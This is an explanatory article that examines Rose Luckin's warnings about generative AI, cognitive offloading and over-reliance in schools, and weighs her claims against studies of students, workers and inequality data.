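# Rose Luckin on generative AI, cognitive offloading and over-reliance

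## Rose Luckin and the background to the warning

Rose Luckin is a British researcher who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) in education since the 1990s. She is professor emerita of learner-centred design at University College London (UCL), and she founded and runs Educate Ventures Research (EVR), a company that sells advice on AI to schools and businesses. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Luckin has warned that people who let such systems think for them may lose the skills they stop practising and get worse at noticing what they do not understand. She does not oppose AI in schools, and for most of her career she expected it to make education fairer.

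Three terms come up throughout her argument. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as notes, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental effort of a task. Most drivers do it with a satnav, an example Luckin has used more than once. She told Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast *Pondering AI*, that people who follow GPS directions are losing the ability to navigate, and added that this might or might not matter.

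Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking. Luckin, talking to the journalist Helena Pozniak, broke it down into planning, monitoring, regulating and reflecting. A student uses metacognition when she gets to the end of a page, realises that she has taken nothing in and goes back to test herself on it.

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images or code. Schools used other kinds of AI long before that, such as maths programs that analyse a pupil's answers and pick the next exercise. Luckin distinguishes generative AI from these older systems, which have far more research behind them as teaching aids.

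### Career and interests

Luckin came to AI indirectly. As she told Rudolph, Grünert and Tan in *Exploring the future of learning* (2024), she failed the exam that then sorted English children into schools at eleven, refused to attend school for a time in her early teens, and went to work in a bank because nobody in her family had gone to university. Later she marked correspondence students' work by post and taught at a further education college, where she had to teach a class of twelve young people with serious learning disabilities to use a computer. The University of Sussex rejected her for economics but accepted her for computing and AI, which she began studying in 1990, in her thirties, with two small children.

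Luckin's doctorate, from 1994 to 1997, centred on learning software called Ecolab and on the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's name for the tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. So she was studying how much help a learner should get long before chatbots could write whole essays.

At UCL she began working more closely with educational technology (edtech) companies. In 2017 she launched EDUCATE, an EU-funded programme that aimed to connect these companies with researchers and teachers. More than 360 companies went through it. Luckin concedes that she never built equally close ties with the teachers, who had no spare time and could not risk using half-finished software in a lesson.

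Luckin says she wrote her book *Machine Learning and Human Intelligence* (2018) because it bothered her that people talked about AI as if it had human intelligence. The book divides human intelligence into seven elements. The first two are interdisciplinary academic knowledge and social intelligence. Four more make up what Luckin calls meta-intelligence, which is people's knowledge about their own knowledge, thinking, feelings and situation. The seventh is an accurate sense of whether one will succeed at a task, which the World Economic Forum's *AI could change the way we measure kids' intelligence* (July 2018) describes as perhaps the most important of all.

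In the same year, TecScience reports, Luckin founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education with the educationist Anthony Seldon and the entrepreneur Priya Lakhani. They did so partly because they feared that a scandal would turn the public against the technology and learners would lose its benefits.

Organisations in the education sector pay for Luckin's advice and give it a platform. Bahrain Polytechnic's speaker biography, *Prof. Rose Luckin*, describes EVR as a provider of training and consultancy to the sector. Luckin told Nevala that its partners and clients had included over 390 small edtech businesses, as well as ministries, school groups, universities and corporate training departments. She sits on an advisory board of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes textbooks and runs exams, and much of her recent public speaking and writing on over-reliance has appeared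 under the Cambridge name. She also has a research partnership with Education Perfect, which sells learning software to schools.

These ties do not all create the same incentives. A consultancy like EVR benefits both when schools want AI and when they are afraid of getting it wrong. One slide in Luckin's July 2026 keynote is headed "The real risk is not AI; it is unmanaged AI", and EVR offers to teach AI management. The diagnosis could still be right, but it also suits her company's interests.

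### The warning, from 2018 to 2026

Luckin's earliest remark that sounds like the present warning dates from 2018, when she said in the World Economic Forum article, "I think we are in danger of dumbing ourselves down." She was talking about exams. She argued that schools measure a narrow band of intelligence, and that people are too impressed by machines because machines do well on the same band. She was not predicting ChatGPT or describing people who hand their thinking over to machines.

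At the time, she wanted to solve the problem with more AI, and proposed software that would assess pupils continuously and replace some exams. She also described an experiment in which she and her colleagues filmed children's hand movements and head positions to judge how well a group was working together.

Luckin showed no public alarm about ChatGPT at first. In her July 2023 Guardian column *Yes, AI could profoundly disrupt education*, whose headline added that this might not be a bad thing, she called ChatGPT "an incredibly helpful assistant". She wrote that human intelligence was far more impressive than any AI system of the day, and that staying ahead of the machines would mean rethinking what education is for.

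Luckin had already expressed her worry about offloading in the conversation with Nevala, which took place after ChatGPT's release. She imagined a salesman offering a system that does the thing "that makes your brain hurt", and said the temptation would be strong even if the system did the job badly. She thought the biggest question about AI was what to hand over and what to keep. She thought it would be just as much of a loss if people refused to use these tools for tedious, formulaic writing.

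In 2024 Luckin told TecScience that AI should make people smarter and not "dumb us down". The phrase was an old one, but the possible cause was now the use of AI itself. She told Rudolph, Grünert and Tan that she writes to find out what she thinks, so having an AI do the writing would make no sense to her. She also told them that what she was hearing about GPT-5, which had not yet been released, was frightening. She conceded that the line between human and artificial intelligence had become more blurred than she had drawn it in her 2018 book.

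In the same year, Luckin's academic article *Nurturing human intelligence in the age of AI* (2024) proposed two aims for schools, learning mastery and knowledge mastery. Learning mastery means knowing how to learn, including the metacognitive skills this requires. Knowledge mastery means understanding what knowledge is, how people build it and what counts as good evidence.

Luckin's tone was darker by December 2025, when she asked in a keynote to the Cambridge Schools Conference, *Future-Ready Humans in an AI-Ready World* (2025), whether teachers were preparing learners to thrive with AI or "inadvertently creating dependency" on it. She spoke of an "atrophying" mind, and listed over-reliance and becoming "de-skilled" among twelve dangers from which schools should protect young people. Her evidence was still mostly by analogy. On one slide she cited research on search engines and memory, satnavs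 and navigation, and gamification. Only one study on that slide, a Microsoft survey of office workers, dealt with generative AI.

Luckin put the same question to the same conference seven months later, in her keynote *Beyond pattern matching* (2026). This time she cited different evidence: three studies of students who had worked with chatbots, and a survey of 1,055 UK students by the higher education site Wonkhe, in which 38% admitted submitting work they could not fully explain. She commented on that figure that generative AI had not created the gap between handing work in and understanding it, but had made the gap impossible to ignore.

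She also drew on a survey in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 80,508 users what concerned them most about AI. Sixteen per cent named the erosion of their thinking, while 27% named AI's errors. Luckin gives weight to the concern about thinking because users raised it unprompted. That is a fair reason to take the worry seriously, but it does not show that their thinking is getting worse.

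Luckin's strongest wording is in her undated Cambridge essay, also titled *Beyond pattern matching*. She writes that we are already creating an "AI-assisted incompetence", a generation that is brilliant at operating tools but whose own thinking has wasted away. Her July 2026 keynote was more careful and is the better guide to what she can defend. In it she said that early evidence pointed to a real risk and also to a way through it.

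Both Cambridge keynotes reproduce the seven elements of the 2018 book, and in both Luckin says, as she has for years, that people must become cleverer now that clever machines have arrived. But her view of AI's role changed. In 2018 she thought AI exposed the weaknesses of exams and offered a way to replace them. By 2025 she was naming it as a possible cause of decline in the abilities she had wanted it to measure.

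### The change of mind on equality

Luckin has openly changed her forecast about AI and fairness. She told Nevala that the prospect of AI reducing inequality had excited her for 29 of her 30 years in the field, but that in the last year she had begun to worry, because big technology companies were driving the change to make money, and that "rarely equates to increasing equality". By July 2026, in Education Perfect's *Where AI in Education Is Delivering, Where It Is Falling Short*, she was calling the way things were playing out "a big disappointment", though she insisted that the potential remained.

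Education Perfect adds that Luckin's *Beyond the Hype* research and a later report, *Artificial Disadvantage*, both found that AI adoption was widening the gap between more and less advantaged communities. The company gives no figures for either and is Luckin's research partner, so an independent source would be better evidence.

England has one. The Sutton Trust, a charity concerned with social mobility, commissioned a survey of more than 10,000 teachers in April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national profile of schools and staff. Latham and Montacute (2025), in *Artificial advantage?*, compared private schools with state schools:

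| Teachers' answers | Private | State |
|---|---|---|
| Have had formal AI training | 45% | 21% |
| Have had informal AI training | 77% | 45% |
| School has a clear staff strategy on AI | 27% | 9% |
| Nobody clearly responsible for monitoring AI use | 42% | 57% |
| Use AI at least once a day | 18% | 11% |
| Do not use AI | 8% | 17% |

Formal training also varied within the state sector, where 26% of teachers in schools with the most affluent pupils had received it, compared with 18% in schools with the least affluent.

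This evidence about teachers shows that richer schools are better prepared, but not whether their pupils learn more as a result. Latham and Montacute also cite a finding about pupils from the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials of teaching methods. It found that educational technology helped on average but helped disadvantaged pupils less. If that holds for generative AI, a tool could raise everybody's results and still widen the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others. The finding covers many kinds of technology, so it is only suggestive about generative AI.

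Luckin's two worries, about chatbots weakening their users' thinking and about inequality between pupils, seem to conflict. If chatbots weaken thinking, the pupils who use them least, including those at schools without AI, should be better off. Luckin's answer, as far as one can piece it together from the Cambridge essay, is that the inequality lies in the guidance. Some children will have skilled teachers who use AI to improve lessons, while others will use a platform with hardly any adult help. The Sutton Trust figures fit this reading fairly well, since the private schools' lead is much larger in training than in daily use.

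Luckin's own slide on equity in the July 2026 keynote is less helpful. It shows AI use among 5,500 new undergraduates by subject, from 77.8% in mathematical sciences to 36.8% in languages, but language students who don't use AI are not obviously worse off than mathematics students who do.

American data suggest that giving poorer schools what the keen adopters of AI have may do little to even out adoption. Campos and Singleton (2026), two economists who studied how schools support and guide the use of AI, found that several features of a school strongly predict how far it has integrated AI but explain little of the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged schools. The size of the school district accounted for about a third of the gap between public schools.

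### "Learn fast, act more slowly"

Luckin still supports using AI in education despite these concerns. She wants it to speed up feedback, so that students get comments while they are still working on the assignment, with a person checking what the software produces. In the July 2026 keynote she recommended it for revising vocabulary and rehearsing interviews, and presented a project at Stretford High School in which teaching assistants use an AI tool to give writing feedback to pupils with special educational needs. She told Nevala that in parts of the world that are short of teachers she would accept AI tuition given directly to students, because then they "get something rather than nothing". But she dreads platforms that deliver personalised content all day while teachers and classmates play little part.

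Her motto for schools, "learn fast, act more slowly", appears at the start of both Cambridge keynotes. She means that schools should quickly find out what AI is, what it does badly and what the risks are, but take their time bringing it into lessons. She told Pozniak that a head teacher should introduce an AI policy immediately, so that staff and pupils know what is acceptable, but hold off using the tools until the school understands dangers such as uploading personal data. A school should settle what it wants to achieve before it chooses any software.

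According to Luckin's July 2026 slides, more than nine in ten UK students use AI tools, so a school that takes two years to decide will spend that time teaching children who already have a chatbot at home. That is presumably why she wants the policy first. Education Perfect defends the slower pace by arguing that the schools and systems that moved fastest after ChatGPT's launch are not necessarily benefiting most, though it does not name any of them.

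## How handing thinking to AI could weaken it

In *How AI is Changing Schooling, Learning, and the New Forms of Intelligence(s)*, an essay for the translation company Translated, Luckin describes the "downward spiral" she expects. Schools reward recall and standard answers, and generative AI supplies both on demand, so learners hand the work over and stop practising it. The abilities they no longer practise get weaker, and learners then need the AI more than before.

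Parts of this argument are older than the essay. The point about schools goes back to 2018, and Luckin (2019) illustrated it in a public lecture, *AI and Education*, with an AI system's record mark on some English exam questions. In March 2023, she told MPs that learners would hand the work over because "our brains are naturally lazy" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

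Other researchers describe much the same loop. The philosopher Andy Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading," though he said only that this can happen. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, also explain why the learner doesn't notice, which Luckin does not. In their account, chatbot text is easy to read, and people mistake that ease for understanding. They feel competent, stop checking and hand over more. As their knowledge shrinks, they get worse at judging the next answer.

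### An essay with a borrowed plan

The first loss Luckin names in her Cambridge essay is that students can use AI to write essays without "structuring arguments themselves". Suppose a fifteen-year-old has to explain the causes of the First World War, and her school gives most of the marks for a clear argument backed by facts. She asks a chatbot for a plan. It gives her four causes in order of importance, with a sentence on how each led to the next, and she writes the paragraphs herself.

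She has done some of the work, but she never had to decide whether the alliances mattered more than the crisis in the Balkans, or discover partway through that two of her points contradicted each other. The essay gets a good mark, so neither she nor her teacher sees a problem. When the next essay comes, she has had less practice at planning, finds it harder to start, and opens the chatbot sooner. She also can't easily tell whether the new plan is any good, because judging a plan takes much the same knowledge as making one.

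Even she could avoid the spiral by working out why the chatbot put the causes in that order and making a better plan herself next time. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that people who treat AI output as an example to emulate can do better later, even without the AI.

The first step of Luckin's argument also needs to be more precise. Exams reward recall and standard answers too, but pupils can't take a chatbot into the exam hall. AI can help pupils get marks only for work they do unsupervised. So the problem starts with unsupervised work at least as much as with the value schools put on recall.

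### Which of the seven elements are at risk

Luckin connects the spiral to the seven elements of intelligence from her 2018 book. Her essays suggest how heavy use of AI could harm most of them, though she doesn't go through them one at a time. The definitions below draw on the Translated essay and her Alelo post, *Human Intelligence (HI) as the Focus of Attention*.

| Element | What it means | How AI use could harm it |
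|---|---|---|
| Academic | Knowledge about the world, across subjects | Learners remember less of what they hand over |
| Meta-knowing | Knowing what knowledge is and what counts as good evidence | They accept answers without weighing the evidence |
| Social | Thinking and learning with other people | AI tutoring takes time from group work |
| Metacognitive | Interpreting and regulating one's own thinking | They skip planning and checking |
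| Metasubjective | Recognising and managing emotions and motivation | No clear route |
| Metacontextual | Understanding how one's body, surroundings and other people interact | No clear route |
| Accurate perceived self-efficacy | Judging correctly whether one can do a task | Good marks for AI-assisted work inflate the judgement |

Unlike the others, social intelligence is not something people hand over to a chatbot. Luckin worries that, although research identifies at least nineteen ways in which people learn, AI tutors mainly support three: explanation, rehearsal and tutorial dialogue. If schools narrow learning to those three, pupils get less practice at working together.

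Luckin told the MPs that schools can't teach metacognition "in a vacuum" and have to teach it within a subject. When the history pupil plans her essay, she is learning history and also practising noticing what she doesn't understand. If she hands over the planning, she loses both kinds of practice. The loss of metacognitive practice matters because Luckin says that AI is already better than people at academic knowledge, and that meta-level abilities set humans apart. If planning the essay taught only history, the argument would show only that pupils lose academic abilities, which Luckin thinks machines have made less special.

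### Knowing when to doubt an answer

Metacognition is the most serious loss because people need it to recognise when to doubt an answer. If the chatbot's plan gives the wrong reason for Britain entering the war, the pupil could look it up in a minute, but only if she suspects a mistake. A pupil who is used to asking herself "do I actually follow this?" has a chance of catching it.

Luckin puts accurate perceived self-efficacy first, but adds in the Alelo post that it is closely connected to all the other elements. In practice, self-efficacy is hard to separate from self-monitoring, because the pupil who monitors herself as she plans collects the evidence she needs to judge whether she could do it alone.

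There is also reason to expect the spiral to be worse here than with, say, spelling. Lodge and Loble point out that deciding whether to offload is a metacognitive choice. Learners weigh the effort of doing the work against the ease of handing it over, often without realising it. Someone whose self-monitoring has weakened will make that choice badly more often.

There is still little evidence on how offloading to AI affects metacognitive skills. Cheatle and Banks (2026) report in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* that when people work with AI, offloading makes their confidence match their accuracy less closely. But Cash and colleagues still list this effect as an open question, including whether people will mistake the AI's ideas for their own.

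### How far the argument reaches workers

Luckin says much less about workers. In her December 2025 keynote, she cited the Microsoft survey of office workers, which found that generative AI had shifted their work from gathering information to verifying it, and from "task execution to task stewardship". This change in their work doesn't show that they have become worse at anything, though someone who only checks reports may eventually forget how to write one.

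On one slide of that keynote she warned against over-reliance and also quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says people will lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI". Workers who believe Huang will find it hard to limit their use of it. She left the quotation off the July 2026 version of the slide.

The history pupil may never learn to plan an essay, whereas an experienced worker could lose a skill he already has. *AI Could Make Intelligent People Less Smart* (2025), a magazine column, gives the example of an executive who has AI draft the kind of email he has written a hundred times.

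Luckin told the MPs that workers' thinking also matters for overseeing AI. Companies that profit from AI promise to keep a "human in the loop" to do this, but she said a human who doesn't understand AI is not much use in that role.

### Helpful and harmful offloading

Luckin accepts that some offloading is useful, and she follows Lodge and Loble in distinguishing it from the harmful kind. They base the distinction on cognitive load theory, an account of teaching that starts from the limits of working memory, which handles new information and can hold only a few new items at once, perhaps four. Some of a task's difficulty is intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to what the learner is there to learn. The rest is extraneous, such as the difficulty of a confusing worksheet. A learner who offloads extraneous work frees working memory for the intrinsic part, but one who offloads intrinsic work skips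 the effort that builds lasting knowledge.

By this test, the history pupil can ask the chatbot to check her grammar but shouldn't ask it to structure her argument, which Lodge and Loble count as intrinsic work. Other requests are harder to classify. Lodge and Loble approve of a student asking AI to brainstorm counter-arguments, yet they also list generating ideas among the things a student misses when AI writes the essay. What counts as intrinsic also depends on the lesson, so grammar is intrinsic in a grammar lesson.

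In her conversation with Education Perfect, Luckin said that the kind of offloading students do depends more on what teachers ask them to produce than on the technology. Students who have to demonstrate their own understanding, she said, "use the AI very differently". If the history teacher asked the pupil to defend her order of causes aloud, a borrowed plan would help her much less unless she understood it.

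This is plausible, but it understates the tool's role, which may suit a company that sells learning software. Lodge and Loble say that a tool's design and the student's goal, whether to finish or to understand, can both influence which kind of offloading students do. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students learned the same mathematics with different tools. Later, students whose chatbot would solve the problems for them did worse than students who had never had AI, while those whose AI tutor withheld the answers did not.

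In the teaching material *Three lenses, seven intelligences*, Luckin (2026) recommends a process in which a student attempts a task, reflects on it when prompted by the AI, and tries again. This depends on the tool as well as the task the teacher sets, because a chatbot that gave the answer instead of prompting reflection would spoil the exercise.

### Offloading or outsourcing?

The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner argues in *Offloading?* that "offloading" is the wrong word for handing thinking to AI, and he calls it outsourcing instead. Jotting down the intermediate steps of a sum is offloading, because the paper stores the numbers while the person goes on thinking. When people ask AI to summarise an article or draft an email, they hand over the thinking itself. Kirschner accepts that outsourcing can be useful, but says it removes practice and that abilities people routinely outsource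 "weaken or never develop".

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave the standard definition of offloading in 2016, as any physical action that changes a task so that it demands less mental effort. Typing a prompt fits that definition. Kirschner is also inconsistent about what counts as outsourcing. He first groups calculators with hammers, as tools that don't think for their users, but a few paragraphs later he lists using a calculator as a form of outsourcing. Lodge and Loble already call the harmful kind of offloading "outsourcing", so much of this disagreement is about labels.

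Still, the objection exposes a weakness in Luckin's analogies with satnavs and search engines, which are weaker evidence about chatbots if chatbots do something fundamentally different. Kirschner thinks the difference makes AI more worrying. A satnav takes over one narrow skill, while a chatbot can take over composing, organising and reasoning.

In BOLD's podcast interview *EdTechnical Series 5 Episode 1*, Gilbert, a neuroscientist at UCL, distinguishes between losing a piece of information and losing the ability behind it. A person who stores a friend's number in a phone may forget the number but can still learn another one. Gilbert advises building foundational abilities first, after which "offloading is very useful". This supports Luckin's concern about schools but is more reassuring about adults who already have the skill, at least if they keep it up.

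Risko, who co-wrote *Is AI making us stupid?*, separates learned skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and attention. Cash and colleagues expect people to lose skills they offload completely, but think the basic abilities may hold up better. Their main reason is that brain-training programmes have generally failed to improve those abilities, which suggests the abilities are hard to change. However, schooling does seem to change them modestly, and nobody yet knows how they would be affected by decades of offloading or by offloading that starts in early childhood.

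Handing thinking to AI is more likely to weaken particular skills, such as planning an essay, so Luckin goes too far when she describes a generation whose own thinking has wasted away. The loss could still be serious, since Cash and colleagues count metacognitive skills among those that might decay.

### What pupils still need to remember

Luckin criticised rote learning in her July 2023 Guardian column. In the later Cambridge essay, she rejected the "tempting argument" that schools can concentrate on skills now that AI provides the information. She wrote that students who offload knowledge entirely lose the "rich network of connections" behind creative thinking, ethical reasoning and wise decisions. The two positions are compatible, since a pupil can memorise dates without connecting them to anything. But her later position is close to what Daisy Christodoulou had told her at the Commons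 hearing in March 2023.

Luckin asked whether something was wrong with the assessments if a system that understood nothing could pass them. She said the characteristics worth developing in people were surely not the ones "we can easily automate". Christodoulou, a former English teacher and now director of education at the essay-assessment software company No More Marking, called this wrong and dangerous. She argued that pupils have to work through problems a computer can solve at once, because they can't reach the advanced ones any other way.

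She also argued for the value of memory, because facts that a person can recall fluently often make creative thinking possible. Someone who knows 70% of the words in a text can look up the rest in a dictionary, but doing so interrupts the flow of reading.

Luckin replied that she had never suggested abandoning the basics. Christodoulou said she had written the remark down. She then asked whether they could agree that schools should teach things machines can do, and Luckin said yes.

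Luckin and Christodoulou disagreed about exams. Christodoulou wanted more of them, because schools can be sure that work done in an exam is the pupil's own. Her company had ChatGPT write eight responses to a writing task that 50,000 eight-year-olds had taken. All the responses it had designed to be good ranked in the top few per cent, and teachers were more likely to mistake a real child's essay for the fake than to spot a ChatGPT one. Luckin called exams stressful, inaccurate and outdated, and would accept them only as a short-term fix against cheating. She wanted schools to assess advanced skills, which would also test the basics, while AI tracked how each pupil was learning. Christodoulou wanted to test basic and advanced skills directly, because the early steps often look nothing like the final skill.

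Christodoulou's position is stronger as a way to stop the spiral, because the history pupil has a good reason to learn to plan an essay if she must do it alone in an exam in June. But the exam would show less about how well she monitors her own thinking over a long project, which is closer to what Luckin wants to measure.

Later writers have also defended memory. *The Memory Paradox*, a paper reported in Duggan's *The ‘stupidogenic society’*, argues that tools like ChatGPT can cut short the retrieval and error correction that embed knowledge in the brain. Lodge and Loble agree that critical thinking mostly depends on knowledge of the subject, but they accept that a few habits carry over between subjects, such as testing oneself and recognising when one is stuck. These habits are metacognitive, so this part of the argument is compatible with Luckin's emphasis on learning how to learn.

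### Does the warning need AI to stay limited?

Luckin often backs up the warning with claims about what AI can't do. In the Cambridge essay she compares it to a "brain in a vat", which processes patterns without ever having lived, and says this is "not a temporary limitation". In the Translated essay she writes that AI cannot develop metacognitive awareness. In her July 2026 keynote she listed four things AI is not good at and "probably will not be soon": knowing what is true, reasoning from first principles, caring about the person in front of it and judging what matters. On reasoning, she said AI matches a problem to similar ones it has seen, and that "truly novel problems expose this quickly".

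The claim about novel problems was already wrong when she made it. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model had no earlier disproof to copy, and nine outside mathematicians verified its result. If this is pattern-matching, then pattern-matching can solve novel problems. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, goes further and disputes the assumed divide between human understanding and machine pattern-matching.

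Luckin's other three limits are separate. A geometry proof has no bearing on whether AI cares about a child, and chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. But lists of AI's limits go out of date quickly. At the 2023 hearing, for example, Christodoulou complained that ChatGPT kept confusing 13 squared with 14 squared.

Most of the spiral doesn't depend on these limits. A pupil who never plans an essay gets no practice at planning, however good the chatbot's plan is. A better chatbot would probably make things worse, because she would be more tempted to use it and have fewer reasons to check its work. Similarly, drivers stop navigating for themselves because the satnav usually gets them there.

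The limits of AI affect how much the loss matters. Being able to doubt an answer is less useful if the answers are nearly always right, although rare errors may also be harder to catch. Luckin's advice on what to teach depends more heavily on those limits. She told the July 2026 conference that the gap between people and AI is "the space learners need to develop into". A child who starts school now will leave in more than a decade, and nobody can say where that gap will be by then.

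Better AI does less to weaken Christodoulou's case for the basics. She told the MPs that schools didn't drop PE when the car was invented, and that people get value from reading a novel even if a machine reads better. Readers of her No More Marking newsletter like to quote a later version of the point: take a taxi if you need to travel 26 miles quickly, but "don't pretend that you've run a marathon". One of them asked how schools can motivate pupils to learn core skills if the high-status jobs that need them become obsolete. The marathon comparison explains why the effort is worth making, but it may not persuade a fifteen-year-old who just wants the essay finished.

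## What the studies show about skills and AI use

On one slide of her July 2026 keynote, Luckin cited three studies of students who had worked with chatbots. Such studies could support her warning by showing either that people learn less from a task when a chatbot does much of it, or that they lose an ability they already had. Only a loss of ability would justify her talk of minds wasting away, but a low test score can result from either reduced learning or lost ability.

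The AI in all three is old by now. The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024.

### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the strongest of the three studies, a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. This is the experiment with different maths tools that Cash and colleagues describe.

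The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book test with very similar problems. During practice, the first group had only their textbook and notes. The second group also had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's that ran on GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full answer. Teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

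The 2024 working paper, a version of which the journal PNAS published in 2025, gives the control group's average and each tool's estimated effect. Added together and put on a scale of 0 to 100, they come out like this:

| Group | Practice | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Luckin's figure of 17 per cent is the 5.4-point gap between GPT Base and the control group, divided by 32.1. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a real but modest loss. The estimate is imprecise, and going by the standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to about 10.

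The carefully designed GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but made no detectable difference to their test scores, compared with using a textbook. On her slide, Luckin promises "a real path through" the risk but leaves this tool out, although it is the best evidence for such a path in any of her three studies. However, it shows only how to avoid the harm.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did damage because pupils were using it as a "crutch". The message pupils sent most often was a request for the answer. They also seem to have copied simple arithmetic slips as readily as faulty logic, though the slips should have been easier to catch. The damage doesn't seem to have come from pupils learning the chatbot's mistakes. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers put each practice problem to it ten times, but pupils did no worse on the test problems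 that matched the ones where it tended to make errors in reasoning.

A current model would get far more of these problems right, but wrong answers don't seem to have caused the harm, so the result may still apply.

The practice work counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave them a reason to copy. But the pupils who used GPT Tutor had the same incentive and showed no measurable harm.

Pupils took the test at the end of the same session. The results show that they learned less from that day's practice, but not whether the gap was still there a month later or whether anyone had become worse at maths.

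Help from a chatbot does not always reduce learning, even when the chatbot uses an early model. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems, some with hints written by ChatGPT. Scores rose by 17% among people who had ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% among people who had no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

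### Chatbot or search engine

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave 91 students at a German university twenty minutes to research whether sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles is a health risk, so that they could advise a fictitious friend. The study randomly assigned 47 of them to use Google and 44 to use ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5. Afterwards, the students wrote their advice without notes.

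The researchers scored the students' justifications out of 7. The Google group averaged 1.87 and the ChatGPT group 1.20, and no student scored above 4. In her summary of the study, Luckin mentions "measurably reduced mental effort". The researchers measured this with a questionnaire, in which ChatGPT users gave lower ratings than Google users for every kind of mental load. The biggest difference was in the effort of making sense of the material, which the Google group rated 4.79 and the ChatGPT group 3.14 on a seven-point scale.

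The study used one short task in April and May 2023, when ChatGPT was so new that the researchers had it introduce itself to each student. Nobody tested the students again later. PsyPost's *Study finds ChatGPT eases students' cognitive load* suggests that the gap might widen in longer or more complex tasks, which is possible but only a guess.

A much larger project supports the basic result. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants tended to gain shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, even when the core facts were the same. The proposed explanation is that people who search have to find and combine the sources themselves.

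The comparison is now out of date. Luckin notes in her slides that Google shows an AI summary above its links and that children rarely click through. A student who googles a question in 2026 may be doing something closer to what the ChatGPT group did in 2023.

### Essay writing with brain recordings

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used scalp electrodes to record the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, eighteen with a search engine and eighteen with no tools, each keeping the same method for three sessions. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Kosmyna and colleagues call the suspected long-term harm "cognitive debt".

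On her slide, Luckin describes reduced brain activity and weaker recall, "with the effect persisting after the tool was removed". The claim about persistence rests entirely on a fourth session, to which only 18 of the 54 participants returned. Nine of them had previously written without tools and now used ChatGPT. The other nine had previously used ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and they showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands.

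Information Age's *Using ChatGPT can dull your brain* reports a simpler explanation from Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia. The people without tools had three sessions to get used to writing that way. When the ChatGPT group finally had to use their own brains, "they were only doing the task once". If practice at unaided writing changes brain connectivity, the two groups would differ even if ChatGPT had done no harm. The study seems unable to rule this out, because it had no group that first wrote unaided in the fourth session without having used ChatGPT before.

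Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found further problems:

- By their calculation, the design needed about 159 participants.
- The results and the discussion contradict each other on the fourth session. In one place the former ChatGPT users quote their essays more accurately than the other group, and in the other place less accurately.
- The connectivity measure compares groups with each other, so a group with fewer "significant connections" did not necessarily have less brain activity.
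- Search engine users could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that the debt grows with the amount of outside help.

The claim on the slide is therefore too strong. Nine people showed lower connectivity in one later session, possibly for reasons unrelated to lasting harm, and the evidence that weaker recall persisted is contradictory. The finding that people remember little of an essay ChatGPT helped them write is more believable, but less alarming, because they had composed less of it.

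### What workers and students report about themselves

The Microsoft survey from Luckin's December 2025 keynote is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published in 2025. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks they had used it for, and collected 936 examples. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

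This is weak evidence of lost skill, mainly because nobody tested the workers' skills, with or without AI. Someone who barely checks an AI-written meeting summary may have reasonably decided that it isn't worth checking, and could still check a contract carefully. The survey also can't show whether the trust in AI or the lack of scrutiny came first. And people are poor judges of their own thinking. The Turkish pupils who had practised with GPT Base did worse on the test but did not believe they had learned less.

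Surveys of students have the same weakness. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" very like Luckin's spiral, but its data came from a survey of 299 STEM students, so the decline in ability is a hypothesis. A more solid finding is that older students and those with more AI experience were not automatically more responsible users, so schools can't count on pupils growing out of bad habits.

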